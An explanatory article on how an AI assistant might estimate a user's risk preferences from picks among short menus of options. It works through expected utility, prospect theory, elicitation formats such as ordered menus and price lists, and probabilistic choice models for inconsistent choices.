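# Learning a user's risk preferences from choices among a few presented options

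## What are risk preferences, and why would an assistant learn them from a short list?

A risk preference is how much expected gain a person will give up, or demand, in exchange for a change in the uncertainty of the outcome. Software that books travel, invests savings or plans a medical treatment for someone needs an estimate of it, because two people who want the same things and agree about the odds can still want different actions. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, illustrate this with two plane tickets. One has a long layover and little chance of a missed connection: a 0.4 chance of a 14-hour journey and a 0.6 chance of 16 hours. The other has a short layover and more can go wrong, with a 0.4 chance of 8 hours and a 0.6 chance of 20. The average journey is the same:

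0.4 × 14 + 0.6 × 16 = 15.2 hours

0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 20 = 15.2 hours

A traveller who cared only about the average would have no reason to prefer either ticket. The two possible journeys differ by 2 hours on the first ticket and by 12 hours on the second, so a traveller who prefers one ticket is showing how they feel about the spread of outcomes.

### Lotteries and what they are worth

Economists call an option a lottery when its outcomes have stated probabilities. Lara Buchak's example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) has a 50 percent chance of $100, a 30 percent chance of $300 and a 20 percent chance of $200. Its expected value, the sum of each payoff times its probability, is $50 + $90 + $40 = $180.

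Expected utility works the same way, except that each payoff x is first converted to u(x), a number for how much the person values it. A common formula for gains is u(x) = x^α, where α is the risk exponent. With α = 0.5, the utility of a payoff is its square root, and the lottery's expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 17.32 + 0.2 × 14.14 = 13.02. Squaring this converts it back to money and gives about $170. This is the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the person values exactly as much as the lottery. It is about $10 less than the lottery's expected value, and that difference is the expected gain the person would give up to avoid the uncertainty.

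At α = 1, the certainty equivalent equals the expected value and the person is risk neutral. The lower α is, the more risk averse she is. (Many economists instead report 1 − α, called the "coefficient of relative risk aversion".) An assistant has to work backwards from a user's behaviour to α. If a user is indifferent between a sure $35 and a coin toss for $100 or nothing, then 35^α = 0.5 × 100^α, so α = ln 0.5 / ln 0.35, or about 0.66.

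That would make her fairly typical. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite laboratory work by the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury, who found coefficients centred on 0.3 to 0.5, which correspond to α values of 0.5 to 0.7. Someone in this range values the coin toss for $100 at $25 to $37. A risk-neutral assistant would value it at $50 and would take gambles that many of its users would refuse.

Several current models are also roughly risk neutral by default when choosing for a user. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered nine language models a choice between sure amounts and even-odds gambles with an expected value of ten tokens. Four of the nine, including GPT-5.6, stayed close to risk neutral whether the tokens were for the model, another AI or a human. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 became more cautious when choosing for a human and valued the gamble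 at about eight tokens, but that is a guess about people in general and isn't based on the particular user's preferences.

### Three places where risk aversion can sit

In the calculations so far, all the caution came from the curvature of utility. With α below 1, each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, so the chance of a large payoff cannot fully make up for the chance of a small one. This curvature describes how much someone values the good, and it can be present in a person who has no particular feeling about risk. Buchak gives the example of two coffee drinkers. One cannot tolerate more than a single cup. The other enjoys every cup equally but would need a very valuable upside before gambling with a guaranteed minimum. Both prefer one cup to a coin toss between none and two, but for different reasons. The flight choices are ambiguous in the same way. A traveller with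 a meeting 17 hours after take-off will choose the long layover however relaxed she is about uncertainty, because the seventeenth hour is far worse for her than the sixteenth.

Curvature alone also explains choices about modest gambles poorly. A coin toss that pays 200 on heads and costs 100 on tails has an expected value of 50. Someone who owns 1,000 and has square-root utility for total wealth would value the toss at about 45, because the curve is nearly straight over such a small part of her wealth. A curve that bent enough to make her refuse the toss would imply absurd caution at higher stakes. The economist Matthew Rabin proved a theorem to this effect. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, an expected-utility maximiser who would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, whatever her wealth, must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining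 any sum, however large.

Maurice Allais had found a more direct conflict in 1953. Most people prefer a sure $1 million to a lottery with a 0.89 chance of $1 million, a 0.10 chance of $5 million and a 0.01 chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 0.10 chance of $5 million to a 0.11 chance of $1 million. With the utility of nothing set to zero, the first preference requires 0.11 × u($1 million) to be larger than 0.10 × u($5 million), and the second requires it to be smaller, so no utility curve is consistent with both.

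One response is to apply the caution to the probabilities instead of the payoffs. In rank-dependent theories, which go back to John Quiggin's work in 1982, the weight of an outcome depends partly on where it ranks between the worst and the best. Buchak's version, risk-weighted expected utility, starts from the worst outcome as a guaranteed floor and adds each improvement, multiplied by the chance of doing at least that well. For the coin toss, Clatterbuck and colleagues calculate −100 + 0.5 × 300 = 50, which is the same as the expected value. A risk function then transforms the chance of improvement. If the function squares it, the value becomes −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25, and the person refuses the bet even though each extra unit of money is worth the same to her.

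An exponent above 1 on the chance of improvement is the risk-averse case, as the squared example shows. One sentence in the appendix to *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* reverses this, describing powers below 1 as risk averse. A power of 0.5 would raise the 0.5 chance to 0.71 and the value of the bet to about 112, which is risk seeking. The confusion may arise partly because α, the power on payoffs, works the other way. A cautious person has a power below 1 on payoffs, a power above 1 on the chance of improvement, or both. The combination can reproduce Allais's pattern. With square-root utility, squared probabilities, and the utility of $1 million set to 1, the sure million is worth 1 and its rival 0.992, while the 0.10 chance of $5 million is worth 0.022 and the 0.11 chance of $1 million 0.012.

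Prospect theory attributes much of people's caution to a third source, the difference in how they treat gains and losses. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, proposed that people value changes from a reference point, usually the status quo, rather than their total wealth. The value curve is steeper for losses than for gains, which is called loss aversion. The theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights, which are generally lower than the probabilities themselves, though people tend to overweight small probabilities. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean coefficient of 1.955, which means a loss counts about twice as much as an equal gain. Applied to the coin toss, with no other adjustment, this gives 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 1.955 × 100, or a little over 2,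 so the average person in those studies would barely accept.

That average may not describe a given user. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) report three representative surveys of the US population, with 3,000 people and real incentives. Around half of respondents were loss *tolerant*, meaning they accepted gambles that included a loss and had a negative expected value. Earlier work, much of it with students, had put the loss-averse share at 70 to 90 percent. An assistant that assumed the textbook figure for everyone could be wrong about half of its users.

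The reference point matters because the assistant can change it. Suppose hours lost count double, and the traveller thinks of 14 hours as the normal journey. The long layover then scores 0.6 × (−4) = −2.4, and the short one 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 12 = −4.8, so she takes the long layover. Now suppose the assistant has just shown her a 20-hour itinerary and she compares everything with that. None of the outcomes is a loss, both tickets score 4.8, and she is indifferent, even though her tastes haven't changed.

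Prospect theory predicts that people will seek risk in some situations. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, note that people often prefer a small chance of a large prize to receiving its expected value for certain, and that risk seeking is common when the alternative is a sure loss. For example, a traveller who already expects to miss a connection may gamble on a tight transfer that she would have avoided that morning.

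An analyst who fits only α to a set of choices will combine the effects of curvature, probability weighting and loss aversion in one number. That may do little harm if the user keeps facing the same kind of choice. It becomes a problem when the assistant applies the number to options with rarer disasters or a different starting point, where the three effects lead to different predictions. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies such a case, a robot moving among people, where collisions are rare but serious. When risk-sensitive users generated the preferences, a learner based on expected utility recovered their goals substantially worse than one based on cumulative prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 version. These preliminary experiments are better evidence of the harm a wrong assumption does than of which theory real people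 follow. Clatterbuck and colleagues think the evidence on the latter is too mixed to treat any one theory as the truth about a user.

### From a top three to a risk preference

One reason to infer preferences from choices rather than ask for them is that people leave things out of their instructions, and may not notice until the assistant has acted. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, describe a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and ends up with a non-refundable ticket and an extremely long layover. In their experiment, 267 people each chose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then wrote a prompt describing their preferences. One AI agent received the choices and another received the prompt, and both tried to predict what the person would pick from 13 new pairs. The agent with the choices was right 74 percent of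 the time, only slightly more often than the agent with the prompt, at 71 percent. Two observed choices were enough to match the written prompt, which is the more useful finding for an assistant because a user may well make two choices during an ordinary booking.

Clatterbuck and colleagues propose to collect such choices from something assistants already do. Many travel sites open with their top three suggestions, and a menu of three can double as a question about risk if the options differ in the right way. Their abstract version offers:

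- a 0.1 chance of $100, and otherwise nothing
- an even chance of $10 or $1
- a sure $4

The expected values are $10, $5.50 and $4, so the user gives up some expected money with each step towards safety, and her choice shows roughly how much she is willing to give up. Retirement savers face a similar choice. The broker Charles Schwab compared conservative, moderate and aggressive portfolios, with hypothetical returns for 1970 to 2014 of 8.1, 9.4 and 10.0 percent a year and maximum losses of 14.0, 32.3 and 44.4 percent. Under this proposal, the assistant would start calibration by choosing the three suggestions that reveal the most about the user's risk preference. Later menus could be easier to choose from, or closer to what she seems to like.

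Dent (2026) reported in September, in *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent*, that Booking.com has an agent that can book trips. *Google is turning AI Mode into an all-in-one travel agent* (Sood, 2026) describes a Google service that compares live flight and hotel information and takes hotel bookings in the US. United Airlines, however, has banned AI agents from booking flights for customers, according to *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* (Stoltz, 2026). An assistant can still give travellers who must book for themselves a shortlist, which is the part of the process relevant here.

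Clatterbuck and colleagues place the menu within a calibration procedure of six steps, which for a travel assistant would go something like this:

1. Decide what kind of preference to match, for example what users say they prefer or what they actually do.
2. Turn it into something measurable, such as a pick from three itineraries.
3. Collect those picks.
4. Adjust a model of the user to fit them.
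5. Predict from the model what she would prefer among new options.
6. Design the assistant's behaviour around the prediction.

They advise against relying on hypothetical lottery questions, such as those in their own menu, and expect that sorting users into a few fixed risk classes may work better than building a proxy that copies each user.

In daily use the numbered steps form a loop, because the behaviour designed in step 6 includes the next menu, which supplies the picks for step 3. Suppose the assistant guesses early on that a traveller is cautious and shows her layovers of three, four and five hours. She takes four. The assistant records a fairly cautious choice and builds the next menu around four hours, although she might have taken a 90-minute connection had she seen one. She may also have picked four hours because it was in the middle, which is a context effect, a change in what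 a person chooses caused by the other options on display. In either case the assistant treats a choice it partly produced as evidence about her, and its confidence grows with each booking. Ellis and Huang did not face this feedback problem because they fixed their 13 pairs before anyone answered, but an assistant that tailors its suggestions has no fixed set of questions to fall back on.

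## What does a single choice from a few options reveal?

One choice from a short menu can't pin the risk exponent α down to a number, but it can place α within a range. Call the three options on the menu from Clatterbuck and colleagues A (the 0.1 chance of $100), B ($10 or $1 at even odds) and C (the sure $4). For a user with utility u(x) = x^α, the expected utilities are:

- A: 0.1 × 100^α
- B: 0.5 × 10^α + 0.5
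- C: 4^α

Which of these is largest depends on α:

| α | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 1.29 | 1.32 | C |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 2.08 | 2.00 | B |
| 0.9 | 6.31 | 4.47 | 3.48 | A |

The choice changes at the values of α where two neighbouring options tie. If y = 10^α, then 100^α = y², and setting the expected utilities of A and B equal gives y² − 5y − 5 = 0. The positive solution is y = 5.854, so α is its base-10 logarithm, 0.77. The tie between B and C has no similarly simple solution, but trial and error gives about α = 0.37, where both options have an expected utility of 1.66.

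A user who picks A therefore has an α above 0.77, one who picks B has an α between 0.37 and 0.77, and one who picks C has an α below 0.37. The range for B is wide, since a user who picks it could value a coin toss for $100 or nothing at anywhere between $15 and $41. That range also includes the typical laboratory values of 0.5 to 0.7, so this menu can be used to identify unusual users but not to distinguish between typical ones.

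The cut-offs depend on all the options. If the assistant raised the sure amount from $4 to $5, B would not be the best choice at any α. A and C would tie at about 0.77, where each is worth 3.45 and B only 3.43. Some users might still pick B, and the assistant would have to attribute that to a mistake or to something the power formula leaves out.

### Choices at the ends of the menu

Picking B gives both an upper and a lower bound on α because B has a neighbour on each side, while picking A gives only a lower bound. A user who picks A could have an α of 0.8 and be slightly cautious, or an α of 1.5 and enjoy gambling. An assistant acting for her would treat these two cases very differently.

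The assistant could put an upper limit on the α implied by a pick of A by adding option D, a 0.05 chance of $200. Its expected value is $10, the same as A's, and the two tie at exactly α = 1. A pick of A would then mean an α between 0.77 and 1, and only risk seekers would pick D. The inference about D doesn't depend on the power formula, because D is a mean-preserving spread of A, meaning that it has the same average with the outcomes further apart. *A Non-Parametric Test of Risk Aversion* (2023) builds on a result that Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz published in 1970, that every risk-averse person prefers a lottery to a mean-preserving spread of it, whatever the exact shape of their utility curve. However, such a comparison shows only whether someone is risk averse, not how strongly. Adding an option can also change what people choose among the others, for instance by moving A away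 from the edge of the menu.

Adding more options doesn't help if people with different risk preferences would still choose the same one. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite a survey question by Thomas Dohmen and others, in which the respondent has won €100,000 and can invest 0, 20,000, 40,000, 60,000, 80,000 or 100,000 euros of it in an asset that is equally likely to double or halve in value. If the respondent applies x^α to the winnings alone, investing everything is best for any α above about 0.44, so nearly everyone in the typical range would choose to invest it all.

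An analyst who needs a number for each person has to assume a value for the missing bound, which can bias the results. Crosetto and Filippin (2015), in *A theoretical and experimental appraisal of four risk elicitation methods*, simulated 100,000 people who had an average α of 0.80 and never made mistakes. One task was a menu of five gambles on which the riskiest choice is consistent with slight caution, neutrality or risk seeking. They assigned an α of 1 to everyone who chose it, and the estimated average was 0.74. In their laboratory data, about 20 percent of subjects had an α of 1 or more, so the riskiest choice isn't a rare case.

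The safest option on the same menu was a sure €4. About 14 percent of the real subjects who saw this menu chose it, which under the power formula requires an α below −1. (For negative α, economists use x^α/α, so that more money still means more utility.) Someone with an α of −1 would value a coin toss between $100 and $10 at only $18. It is hard to believe that one student in seven is that cautious. Crosetto and Filippin suspect that people find a riskless option attractive in itself. If so, even the one-sided bound is unreliable.

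### Menus, price lists and pairs

The A, B, C menu is an ordered menu, where the options run from safe to risky and the user picks one. *Attitudes toward Risk* (Binswanger, 1980) used this format with 240 farming households in rural India. Many participants could not read, so they received photographs of the payoffs in coins. The safest option was a sure 50 rupees. Each of the others paid one of two amounts, depending on a coin toss: 45 or 95 rupees, 40 or 120, 30 or 150, 10 or 190, and nothing or 200. When Binswanger played this game for real money with 118 household heads, three quarters chose either the 40-or-120 option or the 30-or-150 option.

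Binswanger also included options that no risk-averse person should want. One paid 20 or 160 rupees, which has the same average as another option that paid 30 or 150, but a wider spread. About one choice in ten went to these options, so even a simple menu with real money produces some choices that the assistant should not take at face value.

Crosetto and Filippin's comparison uses a five-gamble menu from Eckel and Grossman's *Forecasting Risk Attitudes*. Its gambles also have even odds and differ only in their payoffs. In the euro version, the first option is a sure €4, and the others are €6 or €3, €8 or €2, €10 or €1, and €12 or nothing.

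A multiple price list asks for a series of choices. In the best-known version, from Holt and Laury's *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002), each of ten rows offers a safer lottery that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one that pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher payoff is 0.1 for both lotteries in the first row and rises by 0.1 with each row. Almost everyone should start with the safer lottery, and everyone should have switched by the tenth row, where the choice is between a sure $2.00 and a sure $3.85. The row where someone switches gives the interval for α. A risk-neutral person makes four safe choices, which fits any α between 0.85 and 1.15. Five safe choices mean an α between 0.59 and 0.85, and six mean 0.32 to 0.59.

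The simplest format is a single pair of lotteries, often chosen at random. Each pair has one cut-off, and the answer shows only whether the user's α is above or below it, like a choice of the option at either end of a menu. Picking B from the A, B, C menu gives as much information as two such answers, B over A and B over C. Many random pairs also reveal little because the answer is predictable. If the choice is between B and a sure $3, the cut-off is just below zero. About 96 percent of Holt and Laury's subjects had an α above that at low stakes, so the assistant could usually predict the answer without asking.

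Here is what each format would show about a user whose α is 0.6 and who makes no mistakes:

| Format | Answers needed | What the user does | Implied α |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C menu | 1 | picks B | 0.37 to 0.77 |
| Binswanger's menu | 1 | picks 30 or 150 rupees | 0.19 to 0.68 |
| Eckel and Grossman's menu | 1 | picks €8 or €2 | 0.33 to 0.62 |
| Holt and Laury's list | 10 | switches in row 6 | 0.59 to 0.85 |
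| B against C | 1 | picks B | above 0.37 |

For this user, the ten answers on the price list give an interval 0.26 wide, hardly narrower than the 0.29 from one pick on Eckel and Grossman's menu. The list is more useful for people outside the typical range. It would place a risk seeker with an α of 1.3 between 1.15 and 1.49, while the five-gamble menu shows only that her α is above 0.80.

The list also demands more of people, and some answer it inconsistently. In Holt and Laury's first low-stakes round, 28 of 212 subjects returned to the safer lottery after switching away from it. In Crosetto and Filippin's study, 20 of 88 subjects were inconsistent, including five who made the safe choice even in the last row, where it meant taking a smaller sure sum over a larger one. An analyst can at least see these errors, whereas a careless pick from an ordered menu usually looks like any other pick.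 Eckel (2019), in *Measuring individual risk preferences*, advises researchers to consider the purpose of the measure, its cost and the abilities of the people who will answer. By that standard, a ten-row list is a poor fit for someone trying to book a flight. Clatterbuck and colleagues mention a slider on which the user marks her switching point, which would reduce the work to one movement.

People may choose differently between the same two options when the pair is a row in a list than when it is presented alone. Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland found in *Eliciting Risk Preferences Using Choice Lists* that online workers chose a lottery over a sure payment significantly more often when the choice was part of a list.

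### Curvature or probability weighting?

All of these intervals depend on the user taking the stated probabilities at face value. If she doesn't, different formats can give contradictory results for the same person, even if she never makes a mistake.

Suppose her α is 0.6 and she also weights probabilities by a standard formula from Tversky and Kahneman, w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.6. She then treats a 0.1 chance as about 0.19 and a 0.5 chance as about 0.42. On the A, B, C menu, A is now worth 0.19 × 100^0.6, or about 2.98, while B is worth 2.24 and C 2.30. She picks A, and an assistant that ignores weighting concludes that her α is above 0.77. On Holt and Laury's list, she makes seven safe choices before she switches, and the assistant concludes that her α is between 0.03 and 0.32. Neither interval contains her actual α, because the overweighted small chance makes the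 $100 prize attractive and the underweighted larger chances make the $3.85 lottery unattractive.

Drichoutis and Lusk (2016), in *What can multiple price lists really tell us about risk preferences?*, argue that Holt and Laury's list is better suited to measuring probability weighting than utility curvature, because it uses ten probabilities but only four amounts of money. They gave 100 Greek students the original list and another that kept the odds even and varied the payoffs. On the original list at low stakes, the best-fitting model had an α of almost exactly 1 and strong probability weighting, so curvature accounted for almost none of the students' apparent caution. On the even-odds list with payoffs five times as large, α was about 0.77. At those higher stakes, a model that took curvature from the even-odds list and weighting from the original fitted a separate set of choices better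 than a model based on either list alone, though it predicted about the same share of them correctly.

An assistant can't make this separation from a single choice. It could assume a value for γ, but γ varies between people, and economists don't agree on what the weighting represents. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, asked people to value lotteries and riskless versions of them, such as 10 percent of $25 for certain in place of a 10 percent chance of $25. The same apparent weighting showed up in both, which suggests that much of it comes from mistakes in handling a complicated description. *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment* re-analysed the data and attributes the match to the 75 percent of subjects who got comprehension questions wrong. If the comment is right, Oprea's result is weaker evidence against genuine risk preferences,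 but it still matters for an assistant because users may skim the probabilities.

The weighting models may also be wrong. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) mapped choices related to Allais's across a wide range of probabilities and payoffs and found patterns that no prominent model explains.

A single coefficient also leaves out other parts of a person's attitude to risk. Two of these are prudence, a preference for facing an extra risk when one is well off rather than badly off, and temperance, a preference for keeping separate risks apart. In the power formula, α determines both, but people's preferences need not follow the formula. Schneider and Sutter (2026), in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, measured prudence and temperance in 658 adolescents and found that they were strongly related to health, addictive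 behaviour and financial decisions. Leaving them out could therefore mislead researchers about how risk preferences relate to behaviour.

### Beliefs about the odds, and other reasons to choose

Laboratory lotteries come with known odds, unlike flights. Binswanger used coin tosses so that, as far as possible, every participant would have the same probability in mind.

Suppose an assistant offers a traveller two tickets. One takes 14 hours for certain. The other takes 8 hours if she makes a tight connection and 20 if she misses it. The assistant puts the chance of missing it at 30 percent, so the second ticket averages 11.6 hours. She picks the first. She seems to have accepted an extra 2.4 hours of expected travel time to avoid the uncertainty.

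But she may have missed that connection before and think the chance is 60 percent. By that estimate the risky ticket averages 15.2 hours, so she picked the one she expected to be faster. Or the 14-hour ticket may be with an airline she likes enough to travel three more hours to fly with it. Then she could be risk neutral, agree with the assistant about the odds and still make the same choice.

Clatterbuck and colleagues have a similar example about two diners, Kate and Tate, who both avoid a fashionable restaurant that doesn't take reservations. Kate likes the food but doesn't want to risk being turned away. Tate is risk neutral and dislikes the food. An assistant that recorded both as cautious would serve Kate reasonably well, but it would be wrong about Tate when the uncertain option was a restaurant he liked.

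The assistant can rule out the airline explanation by offering two tickets on the same airline. Beliefs are harder to deal with, because the assistant can state a 30 percent chance of a missed connection but can't make the traveller believe it. It could ask her what she thinks the chance is, but that adds another question.

### Why uncertain decisions can reveal more

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, prove that in a simple setting, decisions made under uncertainty are better for learning preferences than decisions where the facts are clear, even though a choice under uncertainty has many possible explanations. Their example is an emergency doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating a patient who isn't having one, and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat a patient who is. If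 the probability of a heart attack is q, the expected loss from treating is (1 − q) × c and the expected loss from not treating is q × (1 − c). Treating is optimal when q is at least c.

An observer who sees the doctor treat at a probability of 0.3 and decline at 0.2 therefore knows that c is between those numbers. If the tests were always conclusive, every doctor would treat all the patients with heart attacks and none of the others, and c could be anything between 0 and 1. Similarly, everyone offered a sure $10, a sure $5.50 and a sure $4 would take the $10, whatever their α.

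Uncertainty is necessary here but isn't enough, because the observer also needs cases close to the doctor's threshold. Laidlaw and Russell show that the estimate will be within ε of the true c, with probability at least 1 − δ, after

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p_c × ε)

decisions, where p_c measures how common cases near the threshold are. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, p_c is 1, and an estimate within 0.05 at 95 percent confidence takes 74 decisions. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes about 740. They also prove that no other method could improve on this by more than a constant factor.

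The proof covers one-off decisions between two actions. It assumes that the observer and the decision maker both know the probabilities, which excludes the traveller with her own view of the connection. It also assumes that people minimise expected loss, and Laidlaw and Russell leave prospect theory for later work. They do allow for some imperfect decision makers, such as a doctor who ignores part of the evidence. If the observer knows which part, the same number of decisions is enough. If not, the problem must meet a further technical condition, and the number of decisions needed can grow with 1/ε², so halving the margin of error can take about four times as many.

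They also recover a different parameter from α. Their parameter c describes how bad one mistake is compared with another, and the doctor in their model has no separate attitude to the spread of outcomes. Like risk preference, c has to be inferred from the point at which someone switches. Holt and Laury didn't have to wait for informative cases, because they supplied ten evenly spaced probabilities in their list. An assistant can also choose the probabilities in its menus, and should need far fewer than 74 choices if it sets them near the user's threshold. The formula would then no longer apply, because it requires cases that arrive at random from a fixed population, and the assistant would be choosing menus based on what it already believes about the user.

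## How can an assistant estimate risk preferences from several inconsistent choices?

The intervals for α in the previous section hold only for a user who never makes mistakes or changes her mind. Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastically more risk averse*, cites experiments in which people often switched when they saw the same pair of lotteries again, sometimes within minutes and with nothing relevant having changed. Suppose a user picks B from the A, B, C menu on Monday and C from the same menu on Thursday. Monday's pick puts her α between 0.37 and 0.77, and Thursday's puts it below 0.37. No value fits both, so an assistant that works with intervals would have to discard one of the choices. A choice model gives every option some probability whatever her α is, so a surprising pick shifts the estimate without ruling out every value.

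### The logit model

The most common choice model is the logit. It assigns each option i a value V_i and sets the probability of choosing it at

P(i) = exp(λV_i) / Σ_j exp(λV_j)

where λ is the sensitivity. At λ = 0 the user picks at random, and as λ grows she picks the most valuable option almost every time. The formula follows from assuming that a random disturbance shifts the value of each option before the user picks the highest, which is why economists call it a random utility model. The disturbance can stand for her own misjudgements or for things she knows and the assistant doesn't. But the model assumes a fresh disturbance for every option at every choice. A lasting fondness for one airline isn't like that, and more bookings won't average it out.

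For V the assistant can use the certainty equivalent in dollars. At a sensitivity of 1, the user is then about 2.7 times as likely to choose an option as another that is worth $1 less to her. Suppose the assistant considers only three types of user, with α of 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0. The A, B, C menu (a 0.1 chance of $100, an even chance of $10 or $1, and a sure $4) looks like this to each of them:

| α | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) |
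|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | $0.05 | $3.84 | $4.00 | 0.010 | 0.456 | 0.534 |
| 0.6 | $2.15 | $4.58 | $4.00 | 0.054 | 0.606 | 0.340 |
| 1.0 | $10.00 | $5.50 | $4.00 | 0.987 | 0.011 | 0.002 |

Now the user picks B. By Bayes' rule, the assistant multiplies the prior probability of each type by the probability that this type would pick B, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If the three types were equally likely beforehand, the probability that her α is 0.6 becomes

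0.606 / (0.456 + 0.606 + 0.011) = 0.565

The α = 0.3 type gets 0.425 and the risk-neutral type 0.010. The choice almost rules out risk neutrality, because a risk-neutral user would have given up $4.50 of value by passing over A. It barely distinguishes the other two types, since a user with an α of 0.3 values B at only 16 cents less than C and would pick B nearly half the time.

The assistant then updates these new probabilities in the same way, using Thursday's pick of C. They become 0.54 for α = 0.3, 0.46 for α = 0.6 and almost zero for risk neutrality. If she had picked A on Thursday, the probability of risk neutrality would have risen from 0.01 to more than 0.20, and α = 0.6 would still have been the most likely value.

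How much the assistant should conclude from a pick depends on the sensitivity. These are the probabilities after a single pick of B, again from equal priors:

| Sensitivity | α = 0.3 | α = 0.6 | α = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.425 | 0.565 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.00 |

The assistant doesn't know the user's sensitivity either, but it can estimate it from repeated choices. Suppose it starts by treating the three sensitivities in the table as equally likely. A user who picks B three times probably has an α of 0.6 (88 percent) and a high sensitivity. If another user picks A, B and C once each, the assistant puts 89 percent on the lowest sensitivity, and its probabilities for the three types end up close to where they started, at 0.32, 0.40 and 0.28. This is better than averaging three contradictory picks and being confident in the result. The assistant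 may still be wrong about the first user, because someone who always takes the middle option would also pick B three times. Only a model with a term for the compromise effect could account for that.

### When more caution predicts more risk

Many applied studies put expected utility into the logit instead of the certainty equivalent. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, show that this can make the model predict the opposite of what α means. Their example is a choice between a sure $5 and a gamble with a 0.9 chance of $1 and a 0.1 chance of $60. People with an α above 0.81 prefer the gamble and everyone else prefers the $5. The more risk averse someone is, the less often she should take the gamble. The logit on expected utility, with utility x^α/α and a sensitivity of 1, follows this pattern only part of the way. The table compares it with two alternatives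 explained below:

| α | Logit on expected utility | Random preference model | Contextual utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 62% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 32% | 40% |
| 0.25 | 22% | 20% | 29% |
| 0 | 23% | 12% | 19% |
| −1 | 33% | 1% | 3% |
| −2 | 39% | 0.1% | 1% |

(Each percentage is the predicted chance of taking the gamble. At α = 0, utility is the logarithm of the payoff. The sensitivities are 1, 2.5 and 5, and they mean different things in the three models, so only the direction down each column matters.)

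In the logit column, the gamble is chosen more often again as α falls below 0.25. This happens because lowering α brings the utilities of all these payoffs closer together, and the logit model predicts near-indifference when utilities differ only slightly, however strongly the person would prefer the $5. If utility is x^α without dividing by α, the reversal starts at about 0.55, which is within the typical laboratory range.

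Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the problem arises for every pair of gambles in which one is riskier and neither is better for everyone, under both standard utility formulas. (The other formula keeps risk aversion constant in absolute amounts of money instead of proportions.) Larger payoffs make the problem worse, because the turning point moves towards the α at which a person is indifferent between the two options. An analyst who fits such a model may find that two values of α explain a choice equally well. The model also limits how risk averse the analyst can estimate anyone to be, even someone who always takes the safe option.

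They measured the effect on 7,928 choices by 253 Danish adults. The average α was 0.34 under the logit and 0.25 under their preferred model. For the most cautious fifth, the two estimates were −0.46 and −0.87. The gap was much larger when they held the sensitivity at the value estimated for the whole sample. The logit estimate for the most cautious fifth was then 0.29, hardly different from everyone else's, while the preferred model's was about −0.9. An assistant that used this logit with one sensitivity for all its users would fail to recognise those who most want to avoid risk.

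### Random preferences and contextual utility

Apesteguia and Ballester recommend a random preference model (they call it a random parameter model), which puts the randomness in α itself. The user's α varies from one occasion to the next around a usual value, and each time she picks the best option for her current α. The chance that she takes the riskier of two options is the chance that her α is above the value at which the two tie. A lower usual value always makes this less likely, so the fault can't occur.

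The assistant can apply this to the A, B, C menu using only the cut-offs from the previous section. Suppose a user's α follows a logistic distribution with a standard deviation of about 0.18. A risk-neutral user then picks B whenever her α falls between 0.37 and 0.77, which happens about 9 percent of the time. If the assistant starts with equal priors and sees one pick of B, it still gives the risk-neutral type a probability of 7 to 8 percent, compared with 1 percent in the logit example. The $4.50 that a risk-neutral user gives up by picking B doesn't affect the random preference model, because the model uses only the order in which she ranks the options.

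It also gives zero probability to an option that isn't best at any α. B is such an option when the sure amount is $5, so if a user picked it, every type would end up with a probability of zero. Apesteguia and Ballester solve this by adding a tremble, a small fixed chance that the user picks without regard to her preferences.

Wilcox's contextual utility keeps the disturbance on the options but changes the scale. For two options S and T,

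P(S) = H( λ × [V(S) − V(T)] / [u(best) − u(worst)] )

where V is expected utility, "best" and "worst" are the highest and lowest payoffs in the pair, and H is an S-shaped curve such as the logistic. The idea comes from experiments on perception, in which people confused two tones more often when the experimenter used a wider range of tones. Dividing by the range also removes the arbitrary scale of utility, which is why the last column of the table keeps falling.

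With the power formula, multiplying every payoff by 100 doesn't change the choice probabilities under contextual utility, but it does change them under the logit on certainty equivalents. At a sensitivity of 1, the logit gives a 62 percent chance of picking the better of two options that differ by 50 cents in value. If all the payoffs are 100 times as large, the difference is $50 and the chance is close to 100 percent. An assistant that handles both taxi fares and retirement savings therefore can't use the same dollar-based sensitivity for both.

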